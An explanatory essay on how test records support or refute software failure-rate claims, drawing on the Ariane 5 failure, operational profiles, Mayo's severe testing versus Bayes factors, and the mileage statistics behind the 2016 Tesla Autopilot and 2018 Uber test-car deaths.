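A test supports a failure rate only for uses like those in the test, however long it runs. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute of launch because of guidance software that had never caused such a failure on its predecessor, Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the board of inquiry, which Lions chaired.

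### A number too large for the software

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement for its main computer. One was active and the other stood by to take over. Both ran practically the same software as the units on Ariane 4.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software in each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, and the resulting error shut both units down, the standby first and the active one about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

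The number came from a function that aligned the units before launch and had no purpose afterwards. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it keep running into the flight so that a launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, as one team did in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The board presumed engineers had kept it because they didn't want to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

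Engineers had looked for conversions that might cause this kind of error and had found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three, including the one for horizontal velocity, either had physical limits or left a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, that variable could not reach the software's limit during the relevant 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

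The designers included the standby unit to protect against random hardware faults, which would rarely strike both units on the same flight. It gave no protection against this failure because both units ran the same software on nearly the same data, so an input that stopped one would almost certainly stop the other.

The Ariane 5 failure does not count against the units' record on Ariane 4. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none could have produced a number large enough to trigger it. For the same reason, no Ariane 4 record could have shown that the units would work on Ariane 5. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated them.

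Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding a unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's predicted trajectory, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers did run many simulations of complete flights, but they used software models instead of the real units.

### Operational profiles

A year later, Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, explained to the European Space Agency's suppliers why software has a failure rate at all. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault, provided that "input" covers everything relevant, including the computer's internal state. The uncertainty is about where the faults are and which inputs will arrive. The failure rate is the probability that the next input is one on which the program fails, so two customers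 with identical copies can have very different rates if their inputs differ.

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, had developed the operational profile to describe this mix of inputs. A profile lists everything users do with a system and the probability of each. Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone service in which fax calls made up 15% of operations and two kinds of voice call made up 18% and 17%.

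Musa used profiles to decide what to test first. According to Littlewood and Strigini, he found that 20% of the operations on one telephone system accounted for 90% of the use, and that 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. Testing the common operations first improved the system quickly for most customers. But testers who work this way may hardly touch the rare operations, such as recovery from corrupted data, and a customer who often needs those operations cannot rely on the average failure rate.

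### How a changed mix changes the failure rate

Suppose an engineer divides all uses of a system into m situations that do not overlap. If situation i makes up a share w_i of uses and has failure rate p_i, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m.

Suppose the manufacturer who claims at most one failure per million uses sells a system that is used in only two situations, one ordinary and one rare. In the ordinary situation, the system fails in 5 of every 10 million uses. The rare situation makes up one use in 10,000, and the system fails in 4 of every 1,000 of those uses. A new group of customers then buys the system, and the rare situation makes up 1% of their uses.

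| | Original customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uses in the rare situation | 0.01% | 1% |
| Failures per million uses, from ordinary uses | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Failures per million uses, from the rare situation | 0.4 | 40 |
| Total failures per million uses | 0.9 | 40.5 |

The claim is true for the original customers, but the failure rate for the new ones is 40 times the claimed rate, even though nobody has changed the system.

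A much smaller change would have used up the manufacturer's margin. If the rare situation accounted for one use in 8,000 instead of one in 10,000, the total failure rate would be almost exactly one per million. If the manufacturer had made the weaker claim of one failure per thousand uses, it would have stayed true until the rare situation made up about a quarter of all uses. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an error in the profile that hardly affects confidence in a rate of one in a thousand can seriously undermine confidence in one in a million.

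The manufacturer would not have learned of the risk from a long clean record. Of the three million clean uses needed to support the original claim, only about 300 would involve the rare situation. By the rule of three, 300 clean uses are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% in that situation.

Testing the rare situation on its own would be far quicker. At a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, about 750 such tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. These tests don't match any customer's mix of situations, so the testers must adjust the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, proposes re-weighting the results for each class of situation by how often that class should occur in use. If 5,000 tests of the rare situation produce 20 failures, the testers can multiply the 0.4% failure rate by the situation's expected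 frequency, which is 0.01% for the original customers and 1% for the new ones. They will still need millions of tests to measure the failure rate in ordinary uses.

### How far an old bound carries over

The manufacturer may not know the failure rate in each situation. An old overall rate can still limit the new one, provided that no situation becomes more than M times as common as before. Writing w′_i for the new shares and p′ for the new overall rate,

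p′ = Σ w′_i p_i ≤ Σ M w_i p_i = M p.

In the example, the rare situation became 100 times as common, so M is 100 and the new rate can be at most 90 per million. The actual rate was 40.5 per million because more than half of the original failures came from ordinary uses, which did not become more common.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) showed that the same factor applies to an upper confidence bound for systems that pass all their tests. They interpret the factor as a loss of relevant tests. With an M of 100, three million clean tests count as only 30,000 under the new mix, enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000.

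In one of their examples, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, are of the least common kind. If that kind might make up 10.2% of demands in operation, M is 51 and the bound rises to about 5%. An exact calculation gives 4%.

Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy requires few extra tests. Another 300 tests of the least common kind would reduce the worst case to about 0.2%, even if the extra ten percentage points could fall on any of the five kinds. Adding 300 tests of every kind would restore the original 0.1%.

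The bound fails when the new conditions include a situation that never occurred in the old ones, because no multiple of its old share, which was zero, is as large as its new share. The system could fail every time in that situation without any effect on the old record. If such situations make up a share s of the new uses, the old record shows only that the new rate is at most M p + s, where M now covers just the situations that had occurred before. To keep a claim of one in a million, the manufacturer must either show that s is well below one in a million or get separate evidence about the new situations. Ariane 5's trajectory put its guidance units in a new situation on every flight, so s was 1 and the Ariane 4 record put no limit on their failure rate.

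Defining situations too broadly can hide this problem. If an engineer treats "the first 40 seconds of flight" as a single situation, it occurs on every flight of either rocket, so M is 1 and the Ariane 4 record seems to apply in full to Ariane 5. But the formula holds only if the failure rate within each situation stays the same, and those 40 seconds included much higher horizontal velocities on Ariane 5.

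Littlewood and Strigini similarly held that a reused software module's record applies to a new system only if the module's own operational profile there matches the old one. They also advised testers to treat a range of inputs separately if they know the software behaves differently within it, even if the range covers only a few critical temperatures. This advice depends on knowing which differences matter. The Ariane engineers had identified the horizontal variable as a possible source of error, so they had reason to check it against the new trajectory. With an unfamiliar system, nobody may know which variable to check.

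### Bad luck, other conditions or a false claim

Suppose one of the new customers has a failure within her first thousand uses. She could explain it in any of these ways:

- The manufacturer's claim is true for her uses, and she was unlucky.
- The claim is true for the original customers' uses, but hers are different.
- The claim covers her uses and is false.

More uses will show whether she was unlucky. If the claim is true for her uses, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand uses is at most 0.1%, compared with about 4% at the actual rate of 40.5 per million. Over 250,000 uses, she should expect about ten failures at the actual rate and at most 0.25 failures under the claim.

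By logging what she uses the system for, she can find out whether her conditions are different long before she has seen enough failures to measure a rate, and possibly before she has seen any. In a thousand uses, she will meet the rare situation about ten times, while the original customers would have only about a 10% chance of meeting it even once. To learn whether the claim was true for the original customers, she needs their records.

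The manufacturer's claim was false if it covered every customer, but true and inapplicable to her if it specified the original mix of uses. She cannot find out which by testing the system, because it fails 40.5 times per million of her uses in either case.

A manufacturer that never stated any conditions for its claim could respond to every failure by calling the customer's conditions unusual. No failure could then refute the claim, just as none could if the manufacturer were always allowed to blame chance. The manufacturer should therefore state the conditions before anyone sees a failure, in terms that a customer can check, such as a maximum velocity or a maximum share of difficult uses. Conditions that exclude everything difficult would make the claim easy to meet, but a buyer could see how little it covers.

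The Ariane 5 investigators could rule out bad luck without more launches. They ran the units' software on a computer with the flight's trajectory data, and it failed in the same way. This is the kind of reproducible effect that Popper asked for. The single flight was enough to refute the assumption that the units were ready for Ariane 5, although their record on Ariane 4 still stood.

Stating the conditions in advance might also have prevented the loss. The units' specification listed no limits on their use. Lions and his colleagues thought a statement of limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and would have shown that the units were unsuitable for Ariane 5's trajectory.

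### When the record leaves out details

A customer can adjust an old failure rate to her own mix of uses only if the record shows the situation in which each failure happened. Suppose the original customers report only that there were nine failures in ten million uses. The new customers should expect about 0.9 failures per million uses if all nine occurred in ordinary uses, but about 90 per million if all nine occurred in the rare situation.

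Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a related gap, in which failures are counted but their type is not recorded. They consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous one (a false negative).

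They restrict each record to a narrow slice of conditions. One slice is dry, daytime city driving at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with a single version of the software. When the car's speed rises from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second, its next decision belongs to a different slice. Even within a slice, it can be hard to label an intervention as right or wrong, because braking changes what happens next and an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

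Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference to compare four assessors. Each assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a looser bound. Two of the assessors know the type of each failure, and two know only how many failures occurred. Within each pair, one assumes that the overall failure rate cannot fall below a tiny minimum, and the other assumes a minimum for each type of failure.

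If there are no failures, all four assessors need the same number of decisions, but the numbers differ greatly once the monitor fails. The table shows roughly how many more failure-free decisions each assessor needs to regain 95% confidence if the first failure comes after about 900 billion successes.

| | Minimum for the overall rate | Minimum for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Failure type unknown | 10 billion | 10 billion |
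| Failure type known | no number is enough | 10 trillion |

One assessor can never recover her confidence after a false positive because she has only ruled out an overall failure rate of zero. She still allows that a good monitor might make false negatives but never false positives. Under the least favourable prior, every good monitor is like this, so her claim that a monitor has a low failure rate depends on it never making a false positive, and a single one refutes the claim. If she instead assumes a rate of at least 10^-15 for each type of failure, a false positive is very strong evidence against the claim rather than proof that it is false.

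Salako and Muhammad show that even a conservative method can make an assessor far too optimistic if she applies it to the total number of failures and ignores their types. They recommend that, if the types are unknown, she calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

The gap is large because the priors are extreme, so its size doesn't measure how dangerous a real monitor is. Few engineers would believe that a good monitor is incapable of one type of error. The practical lesson is that developers should record the type of each failure, because nobody can recover it from the total number of failures.

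Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment, and they did not model a change in driving conditions. They also found that clustered outcomes can make a clean record misleading. An excellent record built up during a stretch of easy driving may be weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in harder conditions.

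## From 1996: Severe testing as an account of refuting statistical claims

A clean record from easy driving is weak evidence for a safety monitor because a poor monitor would probably have a clean record too. Deborah Mayo built a general account of evidence on this idea, starting with her 1996 book *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*. She calls it error statistics because she judges a method by its error probabilities, the chances that it will lead people to misinterpret their data. In the 1996 book she applied statistics to philosophical problems such as induction, and in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) she turned to disputes among statisticians about what their tests show.

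### The severity requirement

On Mayo's account, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it had it been false. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, split this into two conditions. A claim passes a severe test if:

- the result agrees with the claim, and
- the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well with the claim, had the claim been false.

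The probability in the second condition is the severity. It measures how well this test, with this result, has probed the claim, not how probable the claim is.

Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who scores very high on an exam so hard that hardly anyone could do so without mastering the material. One could defend passing her by saying that examiners who pass students with such scores will rarely be wrong in the long run. Mayo and Spanos prefer to say that the score is good evidence that this particular student has mastered the material.

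To apply the idea to failure counts, suppose a system fails k times in n uses and someone claims that its failure rate p is at most r. Results with more failures agree less well with that claim, so its severity is

SEV(p ≤ r) = P(more than k failures, if p = r) = 1 − e^(−nr) × [1 + nr + … + (nr)^k / k!].

The claim is false at any rate above r, and all those rates make more than k failures even more probable, so the calculation at r gives the lowest value. For the opposite claim, results with fewer failures agree less well:

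SEV(p > r) = P(fewer than k failures, if p = r).

With one failure, the two formulas reduce to 1 − e^(−nr) × (1 + nr) and e^(−nr). The table applies them to a test of a million uses, first with one failure and then with four, the smallest number that would lead a tester to reject the manufacturer's claim at the 5% level.

| Claim about the failure rate | Severity after one failure | Severity after four failures |
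|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per million | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| At most 2 per million | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| At most 5 per million | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| More than 0.05 per million | 0.95 | over 0.999 |
| More than 1 per million | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| More than 2 per million | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| More than 5 per million | 0.007 | 0.27 |

One failure in a million uses does not refute the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per million, because the claim that the rate is higher has a severity of only 0.37. But the original claim hasn't passed a severe test either. If the true rate were just over 1 per million, there would be only a 26% chance of seeing more than one failure, so the test would probably not have revealed the problem. Mayo and Spanos accept that data can be poor evidence both for a claim and for its denial.

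Their own examples use averages, which can take any value, and there the severities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. With failure counts they don't, because a repeat of the test could also give exactly one failure, which would fit each claim just as well as the observed result does. Counting these ties in the critic's favour would raise the severity of "more than 1 per million" to 0.74. That seems too generous, since one failure is the number expected at the manufacturer's maximum rate.

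### A report instead of a verdict

A Neyman–Pearson test ends with a decision to reject a claim or keep it. Mayo and Spanos use the same test but also report which rates the result has ruled out and which it hasn't. After one failure in a million uses, they would report that the data are good evidence against rates above 5 per million but poor evidence against a rate of 2 per million. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo adds that a tester should always report at least one claim that the data do not support.

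This prevents two common mistakes. The first is treating a failure to reject a claim as support for it. Mayo and Spanos invent a tester, Ms Rosy, who concludes from a non-significant result that any departure from the claimed value is tiny, although her test would probably have missed a larger one. A manufacturer makes the same mistake by announcing that one failure in a million uses confirms a rate of "at most 1 per million".

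Neyman himself had warned against it in the 1950s and advised testers to check the power of the test first. In the million-use test, the power to detect a rate of 5 per million is 0.73. The power is the same for any result that doesn't reject the claim, whereas the severity of "at most 5 per million" is 0.99 after no failures, 0.96 after one and 0.73 after three. The power therefore equals the lowest severity that any of these results can give, which occurs when the result falls just short of rejecting the claim.

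The other mistake is to read too much into a rejection. Four failures in a million uses justify the claim "more than 1 per million", with a severity of 0.98, but not "more than 5 per million". When two results are equally significant, the one from the longer test indicates a smaller departure from the claim. If a system fails 122 times in 100 million uses, the p-value is 1.8%, almost the same as for four failures in a million. But the severity of "more than 1.5 per million" is 0.93 after the shorter test and less than 0.01 after the longer one.

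Confidence bounds provide much of the information in this report. After one failure, the claim that the rate is "at most 4.74 per million" passes with a severity of 0.95, and 4.74 per million is also the 95% upper confidence bound. Mayo and Spanos reply that a bound does not distinguish among the rates below it, although the data may be poor evidence for many of them. A buyer who wants only one number loses little by using the bound, but the fuller report would show her that a rate of 1 per million is not established merely because it lies below 4.74.

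### How Mayo keeps falsification

In *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, an excerpt from her 2018 book, Mayo argues that logic alone can rarely refute an interesting scientific claim. Her example is the seemingly universal claim that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid. Researchers studying kuru, a fatal brain disease in New Guinea, found that a protein alone seemed to transmit it. The biochemist Stanley Prusiner at first suspected a mistake, but his preparations kept showing protein and no nucleic acid, and researchers eventually transmitted the disease to animals in experiments. It was still logically possible that nucleic acid was involved, but Mayo thinks that anyone who kept defending the old claim on that ground would have learned nothing more about these diseases.

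She therefore counts a claim as falsified when its denial passes a severe test. By this standard, four failures in a million uses falsify "at most 1 per million", but one failure does not.

Refuting a statistical claim by severe testing requires induction, which Popper refused to accept. Calling a test severe means claiming that it would reliably expose a false claim, and rejecting "at most 1 per million" means accepting that the true rate is higher. Both conclusions are inductive because they go beyond the observed data. Mayo concedes that nobody can be a falsificationist in her sense and remain a strict deductivist. Giving up strict deductivism seems worthwhile, because Popper's own rule for probability statements already relied on a decision that logic could not justify.

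Her standard also applies to critics. Mayo objects to the argument that models need no testing because all of them are false, since a method that always concludes that a claim is false would do so even when the claim is true. The same objection applies to rejecting "at most 1 per million" after any failure, however long the record, since even a system that just meets the claim will eventually fail. One failure in ten million uses gives "more than 1 per million" a severity of 0.00005 and the manufacturer's claim a severity of 0.9995.

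A high severity calculated from one test is only an indication until someone has checked the assumptions behind it. If one fault can spoil several uses in a row, four failures may come from a single fault, and the calculated severity of 0.98 is then wrong. Mayo also endorses Fisher's demand for "not an isolated record, but a reliable method of procedure". Fisher held that researchers have demonstrated an effect only when they know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result. Popper's demand for reproducible effects is similar.

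Suppose a system's true rate is 5 per million and it fails once in its first 51,000 uses. That result is barely significant at the 5% level, but a repeat of the same test would show no failure about 77% of the time. The tester hasn't met Fisher's standard, even though she is right that the claim is false. A test of three million uses would meet the standard, because it would reject the claim about 99% of the time.

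### Failures found by searching

Suppose a critic looks through the records of a hundred systems, each with 10,000 uses, and finds one that has failed once. If he presents that system alone, the claim that its failure rate is more than 1 per million seems to pass with a severity of 0.99, because a system with a rate of exactly 1 per million has only a 1% chance of failing within 10,000 uses.

Mayo would ask how often the whole procedure would turn up a failure even if every system met the claimed rate. If all hundred systems have a rate of exactly one in a million, the critic has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, which reduces the severity to 0.37. The severity is the same as for one failure in a million uses, because the critic has looked through a million uses.

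Her own example is a medical trial that finds no overall benefit. The researchers then search the data until they find some group of patients who did better on the treatment. She compares them to a marksman who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of bullet holes. Because the researchers chose the hypothesis to fit the data, it would probably have fit even if the treatment did nothing.

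Mayo accepts some searches. Suppose investigators know that a system crashed and try hundreds of inputs until one makes it crash again. If harmless inputs almost never crash the system, this search is unlikely to identify the wrong input as the cause. She makes a similar point about searching for a DNA match, where the effect to be explained is already known.

Rubin (2025) explains in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. This ratio does not account for how a researcher chose the hypothesis or the evidence. Popper relied on other scientists to correct a biased colleague by criticising his theory and testing it further. That works well when critics can run new tests,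 but a buyer who must decide from one published record needs to know how its author selected it.

### Severity as risky prediction

Bayesians have their own version of severity. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that Mayo leaves out Popper's preference for risky predictions. Forecasting which three days next month will have rain is riskier than forecasting only that three days will, and deserves more credit if the forecast is correct.

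They measure evidence with the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses, averaged over prior probabilities where a hypothesis covers a range of values. In one example, two treatments have unknown success rates. A specific hypothesis puts one rate at 20–30% and the other at 70–80%, while a vague one puts one below 50% and the other above. When the data fit both hypotheses, eight patients give the specific one a Bayes factor of 4.4, while forty give the vague one only 3.9. The specific hypothesis also loses support faster when the data don't fit.

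By this measure, "at most 1 per million" is extremely risky. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the claim covers only a millionth of the possibilities. After one failure in a million uses, the claim's probability rises to 26%, so the Bayes factor in its favour, compared with a model that allows every rate, is about 264,000. On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, anything above 100 is "extreme evidence", yet the claim is still more likely false than true. The 26% matches Mayo's severity because, with this prior, both calculations use the same formula.

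Van Dongen and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody should start with such a prior, since no buyer thinks the system might fail half the time. They want researchers to choose priors and rival hypotheses that reflect what is known. Suppose a critic has alleged a rate of 5 failures per million uses. One failure in a million uses is about 11 times more probable if the rate is 1 per million than if it is 5 per million, which counts as "strong evidence" for the lower rate.

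They also require that the test have only a small chance of producing misleading evidence. This test meets that requirement, because if the critic were right, a result favouring 1 per million this strongly would occur only about 4% of the time. So by their criteria, the single failure is evidence for a rate of 1 per million.

Mayo objects that the true rate might be neither 1 nor 5 per million. If it were 2 per million, a million-use test would produce the same "strong evidence" for 1 over 5 about 41% of the time. She calls treating evidence against one rival as evidence against all of them the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. A Bayesian could use 2 per million as the rival instead, but the ratio would then fall to 1.4, which is hardly any evidence. Mayo's requirement suits the manufacturer's claim better, because "at most 1 per million" is true only if every higher rate is false.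 She directs her objection at tests that rely on Bayes factors, not at Bayesian inference in general.

Van Dongen and colleagues also argue that severity ignores context. In one of Mayo's examples, engineers take 100 temperature measurements of the water leaving a plant and get an average of 152°F, with a standard error of 1°F. A temperature of 153°F would be an emergency. The claim that the true mean exceeds 153°F has a severity of 0.16, whether the water is normally at 150°F or 100°F. The critics think that if 100°F were normal, an average of 152°F would obviously call for emergency measures.

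Mayo replies that anyone who infers a mean of 153°F from such a result follows a procedure that is wrong 84% of the time. If 100°F were normal, she would first suspect a faulty thermometer. She also separates what to infer from what to do. The engineers could reasonably act on the well-tested claim that the water is above 150°F.

The same disagreement arises over a failure in a customer's first hundred uses. In a Bayes factor test, the likelihood ratio of about 3,700 counts as extreme evidence for a failure rate of one in a hundred over one in a million. On Mayo's account, the claim "more than 1 in 100" has a severity of 0.37, and the strongest claim the customer can make with a severity of 0.95 is about "more than 1 in 2,000". The customer would reject the manufacturer's claim using either method, but would report a different failure rate to the next buyer.

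### The likelihood principle

The likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, underlies these disputes. According to this principle, all the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses is contained in the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant.

Suppose two testers each record 999,999 successes followed by one failure. One had planned to stop after a million uses, and the other at the first failure. The Bayes factor for any two rates is the same in both cases, but the severity of "at most 1 per million" is 0.26 under the first plan and 0.63 under the second. Under the second plan, a result is less favourable to the claim if the failure comes before the millionth use, which has a 63% chance of happening at a rate of 1 per million.

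A tester's private plan can affect what her record shows, though this may seem odd. Part of the gap comes from ties, which are common in counts and almost impossible in waiting times. But plans can also make errors much more frequent. Mayo cites Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who defended the likelihood principle in 1963 but admitted that a researcher who keeps sampling until a result is nominally significant is certain to eventually reject a true precise hypothesis.

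If the critic names the rival failure rate in advance, Bayes factors still limit how often the results will look bad for a true claim, no matter when he stops testing. Mayo says that this guarantee holds only for two precise hypotheses chosen beforehand. That is slightly too strict, because it also holds if the critic considers several higher rates and fixes their weights before the test.

Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayesian assessment of evidence "stays the same" however severe the test was, and they treat severity as part of planning experiments. Mayo replies that they cannot then also require a low chance of misleading evidence in order to have evidence. She suggests that they report severity alongside the Bayes factor.

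The principle also makes the critic's search through a hundred systems irrelevant. The system he found had failed once in 10,000 uses, which is about 37 times more probable if the failure rate is one in 10,000 than if it is one in a million. That ratio counts as "very strong evidence" whether he looked at one system or a hundred, while Mayo lowers the severity from 0.99 to 0.37 because of the search.

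A Bayesian who thinks that one system in a hundred is bad may still be cautious, because her odds after the failure are about 2.7 to 1 that this one is sound. Mayo objects that a low prior "misidentifies what the problem really is", because the search has weakened the test, not the believability of the claim. But when a buyer sees only the record that the critic chose to show her, that choice is part of her data. A careful Bayesian would then ask how probable it was that the critic would have a failure to show, and would arrive at Mayo's 63%.

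The two sides still disagree when the buyer can see all hundred records and has good reason to suspect the system that failed, but the critic did not name that system in advance. The Bayesian counts the failure against the system in full, but Mayo does not. Another 10,000 uses of that system could resolve the disagreement, because a second failure would have only a 1% chance under the manufacturer's claim and nobody would have had to search for it.

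## 2016 and 2018: The Tesla Autopilot and Uber test-car deaths

In April 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the nonprofit RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Weeks later, a driver in Florida died in a Tesla that was steering itself. The researchers took their standard from American roads in 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

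### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's first result is the rule of three applied to the human rate, with n as the number of miles without a death:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

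A clean record of 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than people. To show that they are better, a fleet has to drive until its shortfall in deaths stands out from random variation. Let h be the human rate and a the fleet's lower rate. Over n miles the fleet will have na deaths on average, with a standard deviation of √(na), and human drivers would have nh. Setting the shortfall n(h − a) equal to (z₁ + z₂)√(na) and solving for n gives

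n = a × [(z₁ + z₂) / (h − a)]².

Kalra and Paddock used z₁ = 1.645, the value for a test at the 5% level. The value of z₂ sets the test's power, and is 0 for 50% and 0.842 for 80%.

| True improvement on human drivers | Power | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5 billion | 225 years |
| 20% | 80% | 11 billion | 518 years |
| 5% | 80% | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

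Over 5 billion miles, a fleet that is 20% safer would have about 43 deaths where human drivers would have 54, and half the time the difference would be too small to be statistically significant. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, then rose again to about 1.18 by 2016.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, he concluded that millions of miles are typically enough, not billions. With no deaths, the two approaches give similar results. Young's type of calculation (which counts only half the probability of the observed result) requires about 211 million miles at the 2013 rate, and RAND's, which does not use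 the normal approximation in this case, requires 275 million. The estimates in the billions are for proving a small improvement.

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths. To show that a fleet matches the reported human rates would take 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock warned that many crashes go unreported, so those human rates are too low.

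In RAND's press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That distance is too short to show that the cars are safe, but two or more deaths within it would be strong evidence that they are not, since the chance of that many at the human drivers' death rate is only about 0.6%.

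### One death in 130 million Autopilot miles

On 7 May 2016, a tractor-trailer turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S in Williston, Florida. The car was on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to Scientific American's *What the First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech*, the car failed to brake, and its driver died.

Tesla's statement of 30 June, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles* (2016), called this the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot use. The next sentence gave the rate for all vehicles in the United States as one death every 94 million miles. Readers could easily conclude that Autopilot was safer, though Tesla did not write that. Two years later, FreightWaves' *It's happened* cited the 130 million miles to support its claim that autonomous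 vehicles were "by and large, already safer" than human-driven cars.

At the national average of one death per 94 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles is 1.38. The Poisson formula gives a 25% chance of no deaths and a 35% chance of exactly one, so a system as safe as the average American vehicle would have a record this good or better about 60% of the time. The 95% interval for Autopilot's rate runs from one death per 23 million miles, which is four times the national average, to one per 5 billion, which is less than a fiftieth of it.

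The death was therefore no reason to reject a claim that Autopilot matched the national rate, but Tesla's comparison was weak evidence for that claim. With one death, Autopilot would have needed about 446 million miles to support it at the 95% level. On the day of Tesla's statement, CleanTechnica quoted a commenter who said there was not enough data for a meaningful comparison.

One more death would also have reversed the comparison, to one per 65 million miles. That death may already have happened, since Gao Yaning had died in a Tesla in China in January 2016 and later reports said that Autopilot had been on. Tesla's word "known" allowed for such a case, but a ratio of 130 to 94 does not show that a single additional death would reverse the comparison.

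More miles would have narrowed the interval without making the comparison fair, because the two rates describe different kinds of driving:

- Roads. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways, where, as Robohub (2016) pointed out, human drivers also go longer between deaths.
- Vehicles. The national figure covers old cars, lorries and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock put the motorcycle death rate at about 20 times the overall rate, and they attributed much of the long fall in deaths to better vehicle design, from which a new Model S benefits whoever is driving.
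- Supervision. A person was supposed to watch the road and take over when Autopilot made a mistake. The 130 million miles are a record of the system and its drivers together.

If attentive people driving new cars on the same highways had one death per 200 million miles, Autopilot's record would look worse than human driving instead of better. The record would still be weak evidence that Autopilot is worse, since even at the human rate there is a 48% chance of at least one death in 130 million miles.

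### One death in about 3 million test miles

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

Uber's mileage at the time of the crash is uncertain. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the fleet had passed 1 million miles by September 2017, a year after the company began offering rides in Pittsburgh. Streetsblog USA (2018), citing Forbes, reported that the fleet was adding a million miles every 100 days, which implies a total of nearly 3 million by the day of the crash. But Streetsblog USA also wrote that Uber had passed 2 million miles by September 2017, which would make the total nearly 4 million.

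At the 2016 rate of 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had an average of 0.035 deaths over the assumed 3 million miles, and a 3.5% chance of at least one. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. It would do so for any total below about 4.3 million miles, so the uncertainty about the mileage doesn't change the result.

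The usual 95% interval for the same record runs from 0.84 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles. This range includes 1.18, so a test based on the interval does not reject parity.

Both calculations are correct. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of putting the rate too high and a 2.5% chance of putting it too low. At the human rate, one death in 3 million miles has a probability of 3.5%, which is below 5% but above 2.5%. If the tester allows the whole 5% for putting the rate too high, the lower limit rises from 0.84 to 1.71, and the interval no longer includes the human rate.

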